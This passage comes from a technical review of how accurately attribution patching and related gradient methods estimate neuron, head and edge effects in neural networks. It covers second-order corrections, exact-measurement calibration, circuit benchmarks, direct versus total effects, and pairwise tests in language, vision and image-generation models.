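| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
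| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

The correction usually helped, but in Pythia-410M the patches were too large for a single step, which more than doubled the error. Using five steps fixed this. Integrated gradients did about as well as the five-step correction when both used the same number of backward passes. In this test, integrated gradients moved one head at a time, which would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task on Llama.

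Both multi-step methods should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, yet on factual recall in Gemma 2 2B both still have an error of about 41%. On the recipient task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. If nonlinearity were the only cause, the error should have kept shrinking. The estimates and the measured effects may differ in some other way, such as in exactly what each procedure replaces. If so, the table overstates the error caused by nonlinearity.

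Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect on the recipient task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at only 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so most circuits built from the ranking would leave it out. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly indicates that the original estimate is doubtful.

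The reliability score is less precise in general. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every unit, flagging those with doubtful scores and correcting only those. But the reliability score already contains the second-order term, so once you have computed it, you can apply the one-step correction to every unit with no extra compute. Flagging saves compute only if the flagged units then get the multi-step correction or a real patch.

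Zhang and Wang's implementation also saves time by computing Hδ for all components together, which brings in interactions between components. In the earlier example of a gated neuron whose two branches have different children, the plain estimates of 6 and 6 were correct for removing one component at a time. The joint correction would lower both to 3, as halving the gradient does. For their circuit benchmark results, Zhang and Wang computed the correction for each edge separately.

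### Whether the error comes from the neuron or the network after it

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the downstream network responds, not from the patched neuron's activation function. They measured the curvature of the output with respect to a neuron's pre-activation and compared it to the curvature of the neuron's activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%. They argue that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are inadequate because they account only for local effects.

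For attention heads, this conclusion is true almost by definition, because Zhang and Wang patch the head's output and every nonlinear step that could cause an error comes after it. Their results for MLP neurons suggest the opposite. The table gives median errors on factual prompts.

| Unit | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Typical reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, pre-activation | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63% |
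| Neuron, pre-activation | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 67% |
| Neuron, pre-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 56% |
| Neuron, activation | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7% |
| Neuron, activation | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2% |
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% | 72% |
| Whole MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% | 68% |

Replacing a neuron's pre-activation has the same effect as replacing its activation with the corresponding value, because the rest of the network receives the same number. The linear estimates of that effect differ only in whether they also approximate the neuron's activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, leaving that function out of the approximation reduces the median error from 35% to 6%, so most of the error must come from linearizing it.

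The chain rule shows why the local correction failed all the same. If the neuron's activation is f(z), then

curvature of M with respect to z = M″ × f′(z)² + M′ × f″(z)

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the activation. The first term comes from the network downstream. The second comes from the neuron's own function, scaled by M′, the strength of the output's response to the neuron. Zhang and Wang's local correction used f″(z) without M′. It was therefore in the wrong units, and its failure says little about whether the neuron's own nonlinearity matters.

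Another of their experiments supports this reading. They tested 128 neurons in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, the last layer, counting from zero. When they patched pre-activations, the error for a raw score was still 33%, even though only the final normalisation and a linear map stand between these neurons and the raw scores.

A first-order estimate of the change in output can be much less accurate when it is based on a neuron's pre-activation than on its activation. Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and the output equals its activation. The activation falls from 0.84 to −0.16, a change of −1. The slope at 1 is 1.08, so the estimate from the pre-activation is −2.17, and a second-order correction improves it to −1.68. The estimate from the activation is exactly −1 without any correction.

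Researchers can therefore avoid most of this error without extra computation by using the change in the child's activation, as attribution patching normally does. Kramár and colleagues chose activations for this reason, and Zhang and Wang themselves recommend plain attribution patching for activations.

The median errors of 4–6% for single neurons describe the typical neuron, which usually has little effect, so the most important neurons could have much larger errors. Attention heads in Pythia-410M also had a median error of about 4%, but the five most important heads had an average error of 69% on factual recall. The two measures use different scales, so the gap between them is not exact.

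### Measuring a few units exactly

A researcher can also patch a few units and use the errors in those units' estimates to correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang did this for MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026).

The GUIDED-AP method patches 256 neurons per layer, out of 14,336 in Gemma. A small sample of these is spread evenly across high and low estimates, and the rest are the neurons with the largest estimates. GUIDED-AP replaces the estimates of all 256 with the measured effects, then adds the sample's median error to every remaining estimate.

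This works because the errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. Suppose five estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Adding the median error, 0.03, to each estimate reduces the total error from 0.62 to 0.49. Adding the mean, 0.124, would increase the total to about 0.75, because the one large error raises the mean well above the other four errors. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

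GUIDED-AP reduced the average error by 11–26% compared with patching more of the highest-scoring neurons in the same time. The remaining errors added up to about 1% of the total effect. Using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead of a representative sample made the results worse in eight of the nine combinations, because the strongest neurons have atypical errors.

The correction is useful mainly when a researcher needs the sizes of many small effects or their sum. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it cannot change their order, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

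The amount of patching needed also depends heavily on the task. In Gemma, patching the 32 highest-scoring neurons in a layer was enough to bring the total error below 1% for subject–verb agreement, but factual recall required patching 5,664.

Zhang and colleagues also tried reusing errors across prompts, this time for attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured a head's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's average score on others. On factual recall this removed 75–79% of the error, but on the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%. They suggest the error increased because the heads they had measured were not a fair sample. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore needs checking on some of the new prompts.

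### Accurate scores and good circuits

Zhang and Wang compared GIM, the last column in the table of errors for attention heads, with plain attribution patching on 13 combinations of model and task, and GIM did worse on 12. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, GIM found 24% of the five most important heads, compared with 46% for attribution patching. But GIM is meant to improve circuits, and a method can do that well while predicting the effects of single patches badly.

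The reason is how GIM changes the backward pass. Attention weights always add up to 1, so when the weight on one token falls, the weight on others rises. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that supply the same vector. If a patch moves all the weight to one of them, the output stays the same. Patching correctly gives an effect of zero, and so does the ordinary gradient. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation, so both tokens get credit.

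The two tokens are redundant, like the children in case C. Giving them credit is an error by the standard of single patches, but a test of a circuit ablates everything outside the circuit at once. A ranking that gives both tokens zero leaves both out of the circuit, which then loses the information they carry.

The measured error also depends on which average is used. Across all the attention heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Most heads have small effects, so GIM can lower the median while making the estimates for the five most important heads worse.

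The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits directly by keeping the highest-scoring edges and ablating the rest, for circuits of different sizes. One of its two summary metrics, CPR, measures how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers when its edges are chosen for high positive scores. Higher is better, and values can exceed 1 because leaving out harmful edges can make the circuit outperform the full model. The other, CMD, measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the model's when edges are chosen by absolute score, so lower is better.

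Zhang and Wang report CPR and CMD for edge attribution patching, integrated gradients with a moving input (called IG-inputs earlier) and their five-step correction. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG-inputs | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recipient | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.24, 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, recipient | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.76, 0.018 |
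| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86, 0.086 | 1.15, 0.070 | 1.33, 0.027 |
| Gemma 2 2B, recipient | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 2.15, 0.054 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47, 0.071 | 1.58, 0.078 | 1.97, 0.051 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school science | 1.43, 0.037 | 1.60, 0.043 | 1.94, 0.017 |

The five-step correction was best on both measures in five of the six settings, so more accurate scores for single edges usually produced better circuits. The exception was the recipient task in Gemma 2 2B, where IG-inputs had by far the highest CPR and plain attribution patching had the lowest CMD. IG-inputs changes all activations at once, so its scores include interactions that single patches miss. Including them may explain its advantage there, although it did not help on the other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also caution that low errors for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

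### From the output to a hidden parent

Most of the units in these tests are attention heads or whole layers. The error depends heavily on the size of the unit, so the poor results for whole MLP layers don't imply that the scores are poor for single neurons. Only some of the experiments include neurons, and in those the researchers measured the effect on the output rather than on another neuron.

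A score can be exactly right for the output and wrong for every parent on the way. Suppose a child with activation x feeds two ReLU parents, and the output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This always equals x, so the output is linear in the child. If a patch changes x from 1 to −1, the gradient correctly predicts a change of −2 in the output. But the first parent falls by only 1, from 1 to 0, while its gradient predicts a fall of 2. The second parent rises from 0 to 1, while its gradient predicts no change. The two errors cancel in the output.

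In a real network, a child affects the output through many parents, some of which switch on as others switch off, so errors of this kind may often partly cancel. But a score can also be accurate for a parent and poor for the output, because a parent soon after the child may respond linearly while later layers do not.

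## Testing scores between two hidden neurons

To test a score for one child neuron and one parent neuron, a researcher changes the child's activation and measures the effect on the parent's. Few published experiments do exactly this. The researcher must also choose whether to count only the direct connection between the two neurons or to include routes through the neurons in between.

### Direct and total effects

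A child's total effect on a parent includes the responses of the neurons in between, while its direct effect leaves them out. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) isolates the direct effect by changing only the value the parent receives from the child.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose that a child x has an activation of 2 and feeds both the parent y and a neuron m that lies between them:

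m = ReLU(x)

y = ReLU(x − 2m + 6)

| What goes to zero | x, as y receives it | m | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| The direct connection | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The route through m | 2 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| The child itself | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

The child excites the parent directly but inhibits it overall, because m subtracts twice as much as x adds.

A backward pass can estimate either effect. The ordinary gradient of y with respect to x is the sum over both routes, 1 − 2 = −1, so gradient times activation gives −2, the total effect. Treating m as a constant stops the gradient from flowing through it, so the gradient becomes 1 and the score becomes 2, the direct effect. In a deep network, getting the direct effect means stopping the gradient at every MLP between the child and the parent. Both estimates are exact here because neither ReLU crosses its threshold.

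The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in this example, but they may not when the parent is nonlinear. If the parent's bias is 1 instead of 6, the parent outputs 0. Removing the direct connection leaves that output unchanged, removing the route through m raises it to 3, and removing the child raises it to 1. The direct effect is therefore 0 and the indirect effect is −3, but the total effect is −1.

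*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) closes this gap with a third term:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

The two pure effects start from the run in which the child is at its baseline, where the parent's value is 1. Restoring only the direct connection raises it to 3, an effect of 2, and restoring only the route through m lowers it to 0, an effect of −1. These effects sum to 1, but the total effect is −1, so the interaction is −2. The direct effect is therefore 0 when a researcher cuts the connection in the intact network and 2 when they add it to the ablated one. A published direct effect is hard to interpret unless its authors say which run they started from.

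### Which routes should count

Someone planning to intervene on the child needs the total effect, which describes how the parent would change if the child were silenced. The direct effect fits better into a graph, because a graph that contains m already has edges from x to m and from m to y. If the edge from x to y also included the −4 that passes through m, the graph would count that influence twice.

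Total effects also reveal little about how components are connected. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts two arrangements. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B receives A's output and boosts or cancels A's signal. Patching whole components can give the same results for both. Path patching distinguishes them because it changes only what one component receives from another, and A connects directly to C only in the second.

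The neuron m in the example cancels a signal in this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation after an ablation comes from components like m, which always respond in proportion to their input, and not from dormant backups that switch on. A full removal gives only one measurement, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The experiments therefore shift a component's signal by graded amounts in both directions. In the example, lowering x by 0.5 raises the parent by 0.5, and lowering it by 1 raises the parent by 1. A backup that switched on below some threshold would make this relationship nonlinear.

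Researchers can also count only some of the routes between two neurons, so "direct" means different things in different studies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines path patching with a sender, a receiver and a possibly empty list of neurons to freeze. Arora and colleagues block gradients at the MLPs in between but let them pass through attention heads, so their direct effect includes what the heads carry to later tokens. Knittel and Pfister count only what the child adds to the residual stream at the parent's own token, and treat attention outputs as separate children.

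Including routes through later MLPs may not matter much when scoring the strongest neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* scored neurons in pythia-1b by their contribution to the output, both with and without these routes. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

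In the same work, a group of neurons remained important for subject–verb agreement as training went on, but their effect switched from one attention head to another. To find which head carried a neuron's effect, the experimenters changed the neuron's activation, then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that neuron's token at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared had gone through that head. A ranking by total effect on the output would not have revealed the switch between heads.

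### Sufficiency, necessity and rank agreement

A set of children is sufficient if the parent keeps its activation when all the other children go to their baselines. It is necessary if the parent loses its activation when the set goes to baseline. In case C, child a is sufficient but not necessary, because either child alone keeps the parent at 1. In case A, child a is necessary but not sufficient, because the parent falls from 2 to 0 without a and from 2 to 1 without b.

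Other tests check rank agreement, that is, whether the children with higher scores also have larger measured effects. These tests do not check the size of the scores, and those that compare absolute values do not check the signs either.

### Edges in a language model

Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to compute scores, and 40 others for testing. When about 200 neurons were left intact and the remaining MLP neurons were set to their mean activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Ablating those 200 neurons removed nearly all of it.

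For edges, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and computed attribution flows using RelP with gradients blocked at the MLPs in between, RelP without the blocks, and the IG-inputs version of integrated gradients with 10 steps. They kept the largest flows and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. RelP with blocked gradients did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

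They describe these 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but they also report up to 500,000 candidates per example, which would make the share 20%. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so 1,000 neurons form about 500,000 possible edges. The share would be 10% only if each pair counted twice. Either way, the circuit is not sparse in its edges, with an average of about 100 per neuron.

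We think this result supports using direct scores to build circuits, but it is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate for individual parents. The test measured the preference for the right verb, not any parent's activation. Arora and colleagues' ablation formula also sets whole neurons to their means, so deleting an edge matters only when it leaves a neuron with no edges in or no edges out. The test therefore mostly checks which neurons remain in the circuit.

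The edge test also has the mismatch described earlier, between scores with a zero baseline and a test by mean ablation. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) found that such a mismatch can matter a great deal, using flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the real animal's. The model has 604 classes of connections, each containing all connections from one cell type to another. Dhawan ablated each class in turn and measured the change in the model's motion estimate.

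| Attribution patching score | Rank correlation with mean replacement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for mean replacement | 0.872 | 0.970 |
| Computed for a zero baseline | 0.126 | 0.933 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen important connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the wrong baseline, the scores could still pick out the important connections, but their overall ranking of connections was almost unrelated to the measured effects. Because Dhawan ablated every class, not just the high-scoring ones, the test would also have revealed connections that the scores wrongly put near zero.

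### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested the six groups of neurons they had found for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor chosen between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

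Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23, from the group "say a capital", had a similar effect across 50 such questions. In most of them, the top answer switched from the capital to the state.

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues repeated the test with groups that software had found and labelled without human help. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero made little difference, but there were exceptions:

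- Without a group for the first token of capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without a group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
- Without an inhibitory group for southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

These effects fit the labels well and are good evidence that the groups matter for the answer, but they do not test the edges between groups. The steering results measure changes in the model's next word, so the claim that the "Dallas" neurons feed the "Texas" neurons still depends on the attribution scores. Suppressing the "Dallas" group and reading the activations of the "Texas" neurons would test that claim more directly, and it would require no runs beyond the steering itself.

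### Predicting a neuron from a few of its inputs

Knittel and Pfister did read the hidden parent. They studied every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all earlier neurons and attention dimensions as possible children. Their score is the variance, across inputs, of a child's direct contribution to the pre-activation:

score of child s = (w · uₛ)² × Var(cₛ / Z)

As before, cₛ is the child's activation, uₛ its output vector, w the parent's input weights and Z the normalisation factor. A child with a large but constant contribution scores zero.

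For each parent neuron, the test kept the highest-scoring children and the token embedding, and set all other children to their mean activations. Only the input to that parent changed, and Z kept its value from the intact run. The test then measured how well the altered pre-activation still separated tokens on which the parent was clearly active (an activation above 0.5) from the rest. With 5% of the children kept, the AUROC was above 0.9 in most layers. In the first layer, even 1% was nearly enough because the token embedding dominates there. In Qwen, the AUROC was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

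Even fewer children matter on any one token, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. If a parent keeps 10% of its children and 5% of neurons are active, only about 0.5% of all possible children influence it on that token. To check this, Knittel and Pfister also silenced all but the most active 15% or 5% of upstream neurons, and the results hardly changed.

The full score was compared with each of its two parts, virtual weight and variance of activation, in the middle layer of each model. Ranking by virtual weight alone did almost as well as the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL, but the full score did better in GPT-2 medium and Qwen. Ranking by variance alone, which ignores the parent, was clearly worse in every model. Choosing children at random was worst, with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.86 even when a quarter of the children remained.

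The variance score's success is not very surprising, because the altered pre-activation differs from the real one only by the omitted children's departures from their means. If the children vary independently, omitting those with the lowest variance gives the smallest possible error. The test then measures how much of the total variance comes from a few children. For example, if five children have variances of 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1, the top two supply 13/16 of the total, and the altered pre-activation has a correlation of √(13/16), or about 0.90, with the real one.

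The ranking can be poor when children are correlated. For example, two children whose contributions always cancel would both score highly and take up two places, although together they add nothing. The finding that a small share of real children is enough is still informative, because the contributions could have been small and spread much more evenly across many children.

A second experiment applied the masks to all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. Knittel and Pfister measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity barely changed while each neuron kept a moderate share of its children. As a baseline, they kept the children whose activations varied most, regardless of the parent. The advantage of parent-specific scores over this baseline shrank when neurons kept between 10% and 5% of their children in GPT-2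 small and medium, about 15% in GPT-2 large and XL, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen.

Knittel and Pfister say that both experiments establish sufficiency, not necessity, and that their percentages are upper limits. A smaller set of children might also work. The experiments also give no evidence about total effects on an individual parent, because the neuron-level test holds everything before the parent fixed.

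### Knocking out children in vision models

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (*NeurFlow*, 2025) tested how necessary children were to their hidden parents in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They count a whole channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. For each parent, they found the 50 image patches that excited it most, knocked out some of its children in the preceding layer, and found the new top 50. The fewer of the original patches remained, the more the knockout had mattered.

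They compared this outcome with integrated-gradients scores for randomly chosen children of ten parents. For single children, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer tested and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. For larger sets, they summed the children's absolute scores. The correlation fell as the sets grew towards 50 children, probably in part because a sum of absolute scores ignores interactions and cancellation.

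In the same test, integrated gradients did about as well as Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines, and better than LRP, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and saliency (the size of the gradient alone). Knockoff, a statistical method, did worst. Cao and colleagues did not include gradient times activation under that name, so their comparison does not show whether averaging over a path is worth the extra passes.

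They also compared their scores with the size of the weights between adjacent layers. For each of 100 parents, they knocked out the 16 children that each method ranked highest. In ResNet50, knocking out the children chosen by integrated gradients displaced, on average, about four more of the 50 patches than knocking out those chosen by weight size. In GoogLeNet, the average difference was less than one patch, so weight size worked nearly as well.

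These tests measure which images activate the parent most, not how strongly it responds. Suppose a child adds 10 to the parent on every patch. Removing the child would lower every activation by the same amount and leave the top 50 unchanged, so the tests would count a high score for that child as a mistake, even though the score would be correct as a measure of the child's contribution to the activation.

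### Pairs of learned features

The largest tests of pairs use learned features instead of neurons. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced such features in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. They chose the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs from their case studies, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. For every pair, they removed one feature in the original model and measured the change in the other's pre-activation.

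The predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 in 51 graphs built around image features and 0.55 in 35 graphs built around text features. Rank correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Ordinary (linear) correlations were higher, at 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features, because the predictions worked best for the few strongest pairs. Among weaker pairs with similar predictions, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more.

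This design tests total effects in the real model, where attention and normalisation can change in response to the removal. The predictions come from graphs that hold both fixed, so reasonable agreement is some evidence that freezing them does not make the scores badly inaccurate.

However, Mazur and colleagues compared only absolute values. To predict influence, they scaled the absolute scores of each unit's inputs to add up to 1, multiplied these shares along each route and added up the routes. In the earlier example, x supplies 1/3 of the input to y directly and 2/3 through m, so its predicted influence is 1. If m had a weight of −1 instead of −2, the two routes would cancel and removing x would have no effect on y, but the predicted influence would still be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

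The results also apply to neurons only by analogy, because learned features come with error terms. In the finished graphs for image features, other features accounted for an average of 46% of the target's pre-activation (not counting constant terms), and error terms for 30%. None of these studies included the same pairwise test on neurons.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports substantial agreement between edge weights and changes in the parent's pre-activation across 36,000 interventions on pairs of features in a language model. The experimenters added a fixed amount of the child feature at every token of one conversation turn, which tests the slope of the parent's response more than the effect of removing the child. They tested only the 40 highest-weighted edges in each graph, so the experiment could not find important edges with scores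 near zero.

### Combining scores over many inputs

All the scores so far are for a single input, but most of these studies report one number per edge for a whole dataset. How they combine the scores can change which children appear to matter. The table shows the contributions of three children to the same parent on four inputs.

| Child | Contributions | Mean | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
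|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Alternating | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Occasional | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

The three measures are related by

(root mean square)² = mean² + variance

The mean score is close to zero for the alternating child because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The variance doesn't detect the steady child, whose contribution barely changes from input to input. The root mean square detects both children, but it discards the sign, so it can't be used to distinguish an excitatory child from an inhibitory one.

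Knittel and Pfister's variance score equals the square of the root mean square of the contributions when the baseline is the mean. Choosing between variance and root mean square is therefore partly the same as the earlier choice between a mean baseline and a zero baseline.

Arora and colleagues average signed scores when they select neurons. This works better for an output than for a hidden parent. Their output measure is always the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, so a neuron that helps on both singular and plural sentences gets a positive score on both. A hidden parent has no right answer to determine the sign, so if a child raises the parent on singular sentences and lowers it equally on plural ones, the child's scores would average to zero, however strong the connection.

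Cao and colleagues sum scores over the 50 patches that excite the parent most, and this tends to miss inhibitors. In case B, child c silences the parent whenever c is active enough. Patches that activate c strongly are therefore unlikely to be in the top 50, so c is mostly inactive on those 50 patches and scores close to zero.

Scores can also cancel within one input. A child may raise the parent from one token or image position and lower it from another. Mazur and colleagues add up a feature's scores over all positions to keep their graphs readable, and note that this preserves the total but can hide such cancellation.

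Before settling on the root mean square, Apollo Research tried applying integrated gradients to a measure of the parent's overall size across the dataset, but dropped this after finding counterexamples in which positive and negative attributions cancelled. In the comments on its post, one reader suggests that single inputs may be more useful than datasets, because much of what a network does is specific to particular cases. A co-author replies that on a single input the relevant direction in a layer is trivially the direction of the activation vector. This is a good reason to use a dataset when searching for directions, but a weaker one for individual neurons.

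The co-author accepts that combining inputs loses information about what an interaction does, but argues that it can preserve the interaction's strength if the threshold for keeping an edge is low enough to catch a sizeable effect on very few inputs. The threshold matters for specialised neurons because a child that contributes 8 on one input in a thousand and nothing on the rest has a root mean square of about 0.25, less than a child that contributes 0.3 on every input.
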